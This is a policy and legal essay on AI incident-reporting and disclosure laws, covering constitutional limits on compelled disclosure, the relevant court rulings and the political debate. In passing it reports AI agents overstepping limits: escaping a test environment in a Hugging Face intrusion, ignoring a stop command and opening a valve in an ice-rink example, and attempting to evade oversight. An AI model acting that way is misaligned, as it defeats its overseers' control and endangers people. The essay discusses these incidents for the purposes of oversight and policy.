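Since 1990, the US government has run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from anyone about health problems that follow a vaccination. The government warns on the VAERS website that a report alone cannot show that a vaccine caused the problem. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it required vaccine providers to report deaths after vaccination regardless of the cause.

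In May 2021, citing reports to VAERS, the television host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after receiving a COVID-19 vaccine. But if 100 million adults with an annual death rate of 1% receive a harmless vaccine, about 83,000 of them will die within a month anyway. So 3,362 reports can't show that a vaccine is dangerous, and since nobody knows what share of deaths people reported, they can't show that it is safe either.

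VAERS has also exposed a real danger. In 1999 it held 15 reports of a type of bowel obstruction in infants who had received a new rotavirus vaccine. The government recommended suspending its use, later studies confirmed the risk by comparing vaccinated infants with others, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

### Context, rates and anonymous summaries

The simplest remedy is to publish context with each report, such as whether anyone has established the cause. The disclaimers on vaccine and crash data had limited success, partly because people can copy a number without the warning beside it. Putting the context in the same phrase as the number would probably work better. "Two incidents, one of which investigators attributed to the model" is harder to misread than "two incidents" followed by a disclaimer.

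Rates help only if they use the right denominator. In 2022 Tesla had about 830,000 cars with driver-assistance systems on American roads, and Honda had about six million. Tesla had about three times as many reported crashes as Honda in total, but about 22 times as many per car (329 per million cars, compared with 15 for Honda). The per-car rate doesn't account for Tesla's better crash detection or how far people drove with the systems on, so it may mislead readers more than the total did.

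AI developers would face the same problem. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. If the company compared all four known intrusions with the 481 million transcripts it scanned later, the rate would be about one in 120 million. Such a low rate can be falsely reassuring if it counts tasks, such as writing a poem, that give the model little opportunity to break into anything. A useful rate would count only tasks in which the model had the tools and access to cause the harm in question.

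California's anonymized annual summary protects a blameless developer from headlines about its own report, but it can also cast suspicion on other companies. If eight companies are covered and the summary mentions one serious loss of control, customers may wonder about all eight. The other seven can deny involvement, but their denials would soon identify the company that had the incident.

The state must also omit information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A summary that gave only a total would be almost useless, particularly if the total were zero. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious had happened, that developers had missed or concealed incidents, or that the incidents had fallen outside the act's narrow definition, as the Hugging Face intrusion apparently did. The Office of Emergency Services could make the summary more informative by including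 the number of developers covered, the kind of incident and whether investigators had established its cause, all without naming anyone.

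## What limits does the US Constitution set on compelled disclosure?

The constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination do little to shield an AI company from a duty to report. The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a more serious obstacle to such a duty, particularly when a law requires a company to publish its opinion of its own risks.

### The power to ask

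The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and companies have sometimes argued that an agency needs a reason to suspect them before it can demand information. The Supreme Court rejected this in *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered several salt producers to stop certain trade practices, and an appeals court had told them to file reports showing that they complied. The Commission later demanded further reports, and the companies refused. Justice Robert Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects a crime or just because it wants assurance that nobody has committed one. Even a demand based on "nothing more than official curiosity" could be lawful, he wrote, if it met these conditions:

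- The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
- The demand is not too indefinite.
- The information is reasonably relevant.

The salt producers were already under an order, so the Commission had some reason to watch them. The Court went further in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), where it let the government require banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not the bank or the customer had done anything suspicious.

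The state AI laws should meet these conditions fairly easily. They authorize the reports, list the reportable incidents, and require information about the danger they address. A developer could more plausibly call the FRONTIER Act's demand indefinite, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control" or limit it to cases of death or injury.

Courts can still block very broad demands for information. In 2019 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked a city ordinance that would have made Airbnb hand over detailed records about its hosts every month, partly because it covered so many hosts whom the city had no reason to investigate. An AI developer that has to summarize its own risk assessments has a much weaker complaint than Airbnb did, though it would have a stronger one if a state demanded every user's conversations.

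### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. L. O. Ward, the oil operator who reported his own spill, lost his Fifth Amendment claim because his penalty was civil. In cases where a reporting duty could lead to a criminal charge, whether the privilege applied depended largely on whom the legislature had singled out.

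*Marchetti v. United States* (1968) concerned a federal law that required people in the business of taking bets to register with the tax authorities each year and pay a $50 tax. Nearly every state treated gambling as a crime, and the tax authorities gave prosecutors the names of registrants. Registering was therefore close to confessing, and the Court held that the government couldn't punish a gambler who refused to register and properly claimed the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination.

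*California v. Byers* (1971) concerned a driver accused of overtaking unsafely, causing an accident, and then leaving. California law required drivers in an accident that damaged property to stop and give their names and addresses. The state's highest court held that this was constitutional only if prosecutors couldn't use what the driver disclosed. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Four justices in the majority reasoned that the law applied to all drivers, that many accidents involve no crime, and that a name reveals very little. The fifth, Justice John Harlan, thought the risk of prosecution was real but that the state's need for the information outweighed it.

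A duty to report AI incidents is much more like the driver's duty than the gambler's. Training a large model is legal, and legislatures chose the companies for their size and computing power, not because they suspected them of crimes. The comparison is imperfect because a developer has to describe what happened, while the driver only had to give a name. If an individual had to file such a report, *Byers* might not settle whether the duty is constitutional.

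The government could also rely on *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), which held that the privilege against self-incrimination does not cover records that the law requires businesses to keep for a valid regulatory purpose. The Court let prosecutors use records that a fruit wholesaler had kept because wartime price controls required him to. It assumed, however, that the government's power to require such records has limits.

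A corporate developer can't use any of these arguments because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Court established this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it applied the rule to the president and only shareholder of two companies. He had to hand over their records even if they incriminated him personally, although prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had produced them. Individuals don't train models with 10^26 operations on their own, so the privilege should almost never excuse a developer from filing.

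Employees keep the privilege for their own testimony. Suppose an engineer switched off a safeguard shortly before the ice rink leak and now fears prosecution. The engineer could refuse to tell investigators about it, but under *United States v. Kordel* (1970) the developer would have to find someone else to supply the information it has.

### When a disclosure counts as speech

A law that makes a company publish information about its products regulates the company's speech, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Whether a court upholds the law depends largely on which of three tests it applies.

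| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict scrutiny** | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| **Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*)** | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
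| ***Zauderer*** | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. The ad did not say that they might still owe court costs, and the Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Judges have since disagreed about whether the test covers disclosures in general or only those that correct misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the narrower reading as a minority view, but note that the Supreme Court has never applied the test outside cases of deception.

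A company that wants a stricter test can argue that the required statement is controversial. The Supreme Court made that argument much stronger in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the *Zauderer* test did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". He added that the Court was not questioning traditional health and safety warnings.

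The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since had to decide which other required disclosures are controversial. In 2019 it upheld a local ordinance that required shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. But it later rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in baked and fried food, because scientists disagreed about the risk. AI developers could make the same argument, since experts disagree about catastrophic risk from AI at least as much as toxicologists disagree about acrylamide.

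#### The two rulings of 2024

A company can also argue that the required statement isn't commercial speech, in which case strict scrutiny applies. Companies won with this argument twice in the Ninth Circuit in the summer of 2024.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on how they moderated content. They had to state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. The court suggested that the state could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies but could not make it take positions on politically charged categories that the state had chosen. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those requirements.

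The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* looked more like an AI safety law. Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a business had to write a report on the risks to children, including exposure to harmful content, and make a plan to reduce them. The business had to give the report to the Attorney General on request, and the state would keep it confidential. The court blocked the requirement anyway. It thought the state was making businesses give opinions about which content was harmful and then censor that content for the state.

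The court indicated that a duty to measure and disclose other kinds of risk might be constitutional. It objected to this law because the risk in question was that children would see speech the state disliked. This distinction is probably the most useful part of the ruling for anyone defending an AI law. Although a model that helps someone make a pathogen does so by producing text, a model that ignores a stop command and opens a valve poses a danger that has little to do with anyone's opinions.

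### Climate reports

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit drew a clearer line between facts and assessments in a case about two California climate laws. SB 253 (not SB 53, the AI law) requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had sued to block both laws.

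SB 253 still requires a trucking company, for example, to report the emissions from the diesel its trucks burn (Scope 1) and from generating the electricity it buys (Scope 2). Without the ruling, the company would also have had to report, from 2027, emissions that other businesses produce on its behalf, for instance in making its tires (Scope 3). SB 261 would have required it to describe how storms, new laws or changing public opinion might affect its business.

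The court let California keep requiring the first two kinds of emissions data. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority reasoned that the figures are facts about a company's own operations, that they matter to investors, and that "[n]o reporting entity is required to attribute culpability" or assign moral significance to its emissions. The court applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the lenient test applied. It also credited studies showing that mandatory reporting of this kind reduces emissions by about 7% to 8%.

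The Ninth Circuit did not treat supply-chain emissions figures as commercial speech because they concern other companies' conduct. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement to disclose them likely unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to collect the data from suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and that the court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement.

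The reason the climate risk reports failed matters more to AI developers. According to Morrison Foerster, the court thought SB 261 required companies to predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and to judge how climate change should influence their plans. It treated these as subjective judgments on a politically contested subject, made within a framework the state prescribed. California could instead have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

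The ruling is preliminary, and one of the three judges dissented in part. The district court still has to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in effect without the supply-chain provision. If it can't, California could lose the power to require the emissions reports that the appeals court allowed.

### xAI's challenge to the training data law

The first constitutional test of an AI disclosure law concerns training data. California's AB 2013, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources of the data, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court in Los Angeles to block the law.

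On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the order. xAI argued that the law was an attempt to influence what its models say by exposing bias in their training data. Bernal found nothing in the law's text to suggest this. He reasoned that a customer might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data before trusting it with a medical question, and he saw "nothing political" in that. He concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech.

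Bernal then chose intermediate scrutiny over the *Zauderer* test, although he was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. Later evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to customers, or that the law requires more than it needs to.

xAI also claimed that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that this claim failed at this stage because xAI described its secrets too generally. Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. The argument has worked elsewhere. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each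 brand of cigarette. SB 53 is less exposed to this objection because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

On appeal, California's Attorney General called the training data summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, supported the state, arguing in *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

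The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, nine days after the climate ruling, and had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The climate ruling probably helps California, because three-judge panels of the Ninth Circuit normally have to follow one another's published decisions, and a summary of a company's own training data seems very similar to a report of its own emissions. But the state had studies to show that emissions reports work, and it may find it harder to prove that anyone has used a dataset summary to choose a chatbot.

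### Applying the cases to frontier AI laws

No court appears to have ruled on a constitutional challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The table shows how the Ninth Circuit and, in xAI's case, Judge Bernal have treated other disclosure requirements.

| Required disclosure | Test applied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that a phone in a pocket may exceed radiation guidelines (2019) | *Zauderer* | Upheld |
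| How a platform defines and handles hate speech and disinformation (2024) | Strict | Blocked |
| Risks that an online service poses to children, including harmful content (2024) | Strict | Blocked |
| Training data summary (2026) | Intermediate | Allowed for now; on appeal |
| A company's own emissions and those from energy it buys (2026) | Intermediate | Allowed for now |
| Emissions in the supply chain (2026) | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |
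| How climate change may affect the business (2026) | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |

#### An incident report

After the ammonia leak at the ice rink, the developer would have to tell California that its agent ignored a stop command and that a coach was injured as a result. The state has the power to require this report, and the company has no privilege to refuse. The report concerns the company's own product and past events. It also doesn't require the developer to assign blame, a feature the court counted in favor of emissions reports. A reporting duty that doesn't depend on fault is therefore easier to defend under the First Amendment than one that makes a company describe its own wrongdoing.

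The requirement is most open to challenge because the report is confidential. The Ninth Circuit treated emissions data as commercial speech partly because investors use them, and no investor or customer will see this report. A developer could argue that it isn't commercial speech and that strict scrutiny applies, as it did to the confidential reports on risks to children. But that argument would also threaten tax returns and most of the reports that companies send to regulators. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), another appeals court rejected a First Amendment objection from a lawyer who had to name clients who paid him large sums in cash. A court would probably find a way to uphold a requirement to file a short factual report of an accident.

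The duty to report deception by a model is harder to defend than the rest. To explain why such an incident qualifies, the developer has to say that it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which requires a judgment about future harm as well as an account of what happened.

#### A model report

The basic entries in a model report, such as the release date and intended uses, are ordinary facts that customers can use to decide whether to buy a product. If any published AI disclosures qualify for the *Zauderer* test, these should. They are more plainly factual than the training data summaries that Bernal let California require, and they reveal less that a competitor could use.

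The report becomes more open to constitutional challenge when a large developer adds the summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, because the summary may contain predictions as well as facts. For example, a developer might report that its model gave a usable answer to 12 of 200 questions about culturing a virus, which is a fact about a test, and then conclude that the model does not materially increase the risk of a pandemic, which is a prediction.

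#### A published risk assessment

The published risk assessment is the most vulnerable of the three to a constitutional challenge. A large developer could argue that its framework and summaries of catastrophic risk put it in the same position as a company under SB 261, because it must predict uncertain events on a contested subject, using the Legislature's definition of "catastrophic risk." It could make much the same argument against the confidential summaries of risk from internal use.

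California would have several good replies. SB 261 required companies to report how climate change might affect them, while SB 53 requires developers to report on dangers from products they make and sell. Developers choose their own tests and thresholds, and may conclude that the risk is negligible. A framework also partly describes existing company policy, and *X Corp.* suggested that a state may require companies to disclose such policies. Finally, the court in *NetChoice* objected to a duty to assess harm from speech, which doesn't describe the theft of model weights or an agent damaging a power station.

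These replies might persuade a court to treat the framework as commercial speech. If they failed, California would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, but the state would also have to show that it could not achieve its aim with a law that compels less speech. The leading developers published frameworks and system cards voluntarily before SB 53, so a challenger could argue that encouraging publication is enough. California could reply that developers who publish voluntarily can stop whenever they have something bad to report.

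The state would also have trouble producing evidence. It defended emissions reports with studies of their effects, but there is no comparable study of AI risk assessments. Part of the case for SB 53 was that lawmakers needed disclosure to get evidence. That is a sensible reason to pass a law, but it would be an awkward argument to make to a judge who expects to see the evidence first.

The climate ruling also gives legislatures an incentive to regulate conduct rather than require disclosure. The court suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies write about climate risk. By the same reasoning, requiring a developer to be able to shut down its model, as in SB 1047, might raise fewer free speech problems than requiring it to publish its views on losing control of the model. Legislators chose disclosure largely because it was the lighter burden, but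 it may be more vulnerable in court.

#### Writing a law that would survive

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to tie disclosures to products and how companies develop or use them, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. A cautious legislature could therefore require developers to list each safety test, its date, its result and who ran it, without asking for an overall conclusion about catastrophic risk.

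Such a list would be easier to defend and check, but it would leave out the reasoning that connects the test results to a decision to release the model. METR's disagreement with Anthropic was mostly about that reasoning. Outsiders could still make their own argument from the results, though they would know less than the developer about what the tests had missed.

Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which may see these questions differently. A challenge to the RAISE Act would probably go to federal courts in New York, where the Second Circuit relied on *Zauderer* in 2009 to uphold a rule requiring calorie counts on restaurant menus. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, which in 2006 struck down a state law requiring shops to put an "18" sticker on video games they considered sexually explicit, because the sticker conveyed an opinion rather than a fact.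 The line between fact and opinion is therefore likely to matter there as well.

The leading developers have limited reason to sue, since they already publish much of what these laws require and a lawsuit against a safety law would look bad. A challenge seems more likely to arise as a defense. If California sought to penalize a developer for an inadequate framework, the developer could argue that the state had no right to demand one. That argument would not excuse lies to customers, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading commercial speech.

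### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump made the constitutional objection to disclosure laws part of federal policy on December 11, 2025. His executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, told the Commerce Department to publish a list of burdensome state AI laws within 90 days. The list had to include laws that might compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. This wording covers both published documents and confidential reports to a state office, so SB 53's publication and reporting requirements were both possible targets.

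The order also directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department set it up in January 2026. In April the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violated equal protection, which is a different question from compelled speech. A developer that has to publish a framework can clearly object that the law violates its freedom of speech, but it is less clear that the federal government could bring that claim for the developer.

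Under the order, the Federal Communications Commission had 90 days from the Commerce Department's list to start considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Commission mainly regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, and its power to adopt such a standard without a new law from Congress is doubtful.

The order did not suspend SB 53 or any other state law, and a president can't repeal one. The order also can't override the First Amendment, which limits the federal government as much as the states. If California can't make a developer publish its opinion of catastrophic risk, a federal agency would have the same difficulty, and so would Congress if it passed the FRONTIER Act.

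## How is the distinction between disclosure and blame argued in public?

Politicians who support disclosure laws seldom explain how disclosure differs from blame. They talk about trust, balance or innovation and leave listeners to infer that nobody is accusing the companies of anything. People who draft bills tend to be more explicit. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has said the first focused more on liability and the second more on transparency.

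Dean Ball went further in a draft federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). One stated purpose is to "ensure transparency in frontier AI systems". Another is to "clarify and reinforce the common law", the judge-made rules under which injured people usually sue, as a means of accountability. Under the bill, companies would disclose information and courts would decide who was to blame. The draft would also have limited state regulation through a three-year national "learning period", meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

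### Disclosure as ordinary oversight

When Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he presented it as a balance between protecting the public and letting the industry grow. In a signing statement quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, he called it a blueprint for "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". He didn't accuse any developer of wrongdoing, but he also didn't promise that a developer's disclosures would never be used against it.

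Governor Hochul used language closer to blame in December 2025, when she presented the RAISE Act as a way to hold the biggest developers accountable for their safety protocols. "Accountable" can mean that a company must explain what it does, or that it must answer for what it did wrong. Supporters of disclosure often use the word without saying which meaning they intend, so people who disagree about blame can support the same bill.

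That December, US senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, James Lankford and Chris Coons wrote to eight AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. They called model and system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" (Office of Senator Katie Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, 2025). A cereal maker prints the sugar content on the box whether or not the cereal has made anyone ill, so the comparison makes disclosure sound routine. But the senators also cited reports that chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts and self-harm among children, and they asked for routine disclosure because they suspected that some products were dangerous.

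Coons has given reasons that don't depend on any such suspicion. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025), he has long worried that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators and researchers do. In a social media post about the letters, Coons (2025) wrote that transparency would create the public trust "necessary to drive innovation".

Anthropic favored transparency rules for a different reason. In July 2025 the company proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework and system cards, and that the law forbid them to lie about following the framework. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that the company chose this approach because the risks had been too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for detailed rules, and transparency would supply the evidence for better ones. The California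 report on frontier AI had argued much the same about transparency.

This argument holds only until the evidence arrives. Someone who supported disclosure for this reason should then be willing to support stronger measures, as Amodei was.

### The House transparency bill

In March 2026 Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. The sponsors argued in *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Representative Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the public generally can't find out how companies test these models or what data they train them on.

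The bill would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a year to write disclosure rules. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094*, a company would have to comply if its model met any of these conditions:

- more than 10 million monthly users
- more than 10 million monthly downloads
- training that used more than 10^26 operations
- performance at a level that could pose serious risks

H.R. 8094 would require the companies it covers to publish the sources of their training data, their models' limitations, and their models' performance on questions about medicine, weapons, elections, hiring, loans and other subjects. The bill therefore covers many everyday harms that California's SB 53 does not. The maker of a free chatbot with 12 million monthly users and little revenue would have to publish its test results under H.R. 8094, although it would not be a large developer under SB 53. But the bill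 exempts fully open-source models, even though anyone can download such a model and try to remove its safeguards.

Jacobs connected disclosure to blame more openly than most supporters do. In a statement quoted by FedScoop, she called transparency "the first step toward detecting and addressing potential harms, assigning responsibility" and building confidence. This also describes the state laws fairly accurately, since none of them stops others from assigning blame later.

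The enforcement clause also blurs the distinction. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the bill creates no new penalties and relies on the FTC's existing powers. The bill would treat a violation as an "unfair or deceptive" practice, so a company that published accurate test results a month late could commit one without deceiving anybody. The FTC would have to give the company at least 14 days' notice before acting, which would allow an honest company to fix the problem, but the label still implies blame.

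Critics were more concerned about lawsuits. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the bill seemed aimed at creating "further avenues for litigation against the technology itself" (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). He comes close to saying that the bill treats developers as suspects, a complaint that opponents rarely make outright. They more often object to the cost.

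Levine has a point, though the bill doesn't obviously create a new right to sue. The FTC would enforce it, and private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. But a novelist who learns from a training data summary that a developer used a collection of pirated books could bring a copyright claim, and several developers already face such claims. Making the summary inadmissible would hardly help the developer, because the novelist would still know which dataset to demand in discovery.

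The best reply is that disclosure would expose the developer to the novelist's claim only because that claim might be valid. A developer that had licensed its books could easily defend itself, but it would still have to pay its lawyers, so an innocent company also has some reason to dislike the bill.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that lawmakers shouldn't frame transparency as an "additional burden that's being imposed". She said people need it if they want the technology to succeed. Transparency is still an additional burden, since somebody has to write the reports and the law penalizes companies that don't publish them, so her argument is in effect that the burden is worth it.

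Beyer said he had consulted the companies and tried to "minimize objections". He did not want them to give away their "secret sauce". TechNet, a leading industry group, supported federal transparency rules in general. In June the bill was still in committee.

### "Regulatory capture"

In the best-known accusation against supporters of disclosure, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that California's SB 53, which the company had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

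SB 53 mostly supports Amodei here. A startup that builds an app on somebody else's model has no duties under the act. "Exempted" is a slight exaggeration, because a small company that trains its own frontier model still has a few duties, but these cost very little compared with training the model.

The charge has more merit for companies just above the threshold. Suppose compliance costs a large developer $3 million a year. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.015% for one that earns $20 billion, so the bigger company gains a small advantage. More importantly, a disclosure law gives nobody the power to keep a competitor out of the market, because a rival can release its model as soon as it has published its report.

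In 2025, trade groups that opposed SB 53 made almost the opposite complaint, that it focused on large developers and ignored smaller ones whose models might be just as dangerous. California couldn't have satisfied both sets of critics, because lowering the revenue threshold would have put more startups under the full law.

OpenAI objected mainly to duplication. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared companies some paperwork, but California's emergency office doesn't get any information from a report filed in Brussels.

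In his remarks in November 2026, President Trump did not distinguish reporting from other kinds of regulation. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quotes him saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Developers can't safely infer from these remarks that he would accept a 72-hour incident report, even though it could pass as a guardrail and few people would call it robust regulation. In his executive order of December 2025, he had already singled out state disclosure and reporting rules as possible constitutional violations.

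### "Transparency will continue to fall short"

Other critics think disclosure alone is not enough. On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media, wrote to Senate leaders. They argued in the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), that transparency "will continue to fall short" unless Congress pairs it with binding standards that the government sets and enforces.

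They also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A broader reporting duty would partly address that complaint, but it would not meet their demand for standards, because a duty to report does not oblige a company to be safe.

Supporters of liability want injured people to be able to enforce the rules. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring federal product liability claims when an AI system harms them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, states that "Big Tech's time to police itself is over."

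In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar describe a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who evaded the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Even the most careful laboratory would have to stop. Like a reporting duty, the harshest proposal in the debate would therefore apply without a finding of fault, although it demands far more.

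The state disclosure laws do not let companies avoid responsibility for harm, despite some of these critics' fears, because none of them gives developers immunity. A developer could tell a jury that it had complied with SB 53, but under ordinary negligence law, compliance with a statute is only evidence of care. The fear is better founded for bills that grant immunity in exchange for publication, such as the earlier Illinois bill.

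A more serious worry is that legislators who have passed a disclosure law may feel they have dealt with the problem. So far the opposite seems to have happened, since Illinois added independent audits to California's model within a year.

### From transparency to conduct

Anthropic helped pass the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, but it changed its position in June 2026. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "it is time to go beyond transparency." His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He thought biological risks might come next.

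Amodei compared AI models to airplanes, which must pass tests before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report incidents promptly.

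This plan would require developers to act in certain ways as well as disclose information, but it isn't mainly about blame. As with the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, the government would judge whether a model was too dangerous to release, and a model could fail that test even if its developer had done everything right. These proposals don't center on compensation either. Amodei moved from disclosure toward requiring permission to release a model, while Durbin and Hawley were asking for liability.

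Congress was also considering stronger reporting rules. On June 25 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which he presented as an early warning system. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents such as a model trying to evade human oversight or someone gaining unauthorized access to model weights. The department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. Moran hoped a narrow bill would attract support from both parties more easily than the broad package then under discussion.

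Moran's bill preceded the Hugging Face intrusion by two weeks, so the intrusion can't have prompted it. The FRONTIER Act followed in July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the Act, says that bill's 72-hour deadline replaced the 15 days in an earlier draft, and calls the change "probably a good call" after the week's events.

#### What the incidents changed

The incidents of 2026 supported both arguments for better reporting and arguments that reporting was not enough. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not tell the EU's AI Office about a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The paper suggests that legal uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health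 portal. If uncertainty was the problem, a clearer and broader definition of the duty would help.

The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence for rules about conduct than for reporting rules. Both companies disclosed it, apparently without any state law requiring them to, but the agents had already escaped by then. A rule on how securely developers must isolate such tests might have prevented the intrusion. A reporting rule could have prevented it only if an earlier report had led somebody to fix the test environment.

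By September the summer's incidents had become a standard argument for binding rules. The twenty organizations cited a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" in their letter to the Senate, where negotiators were already discussing a duty of care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture, but called for developers to slow down and argued that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up.

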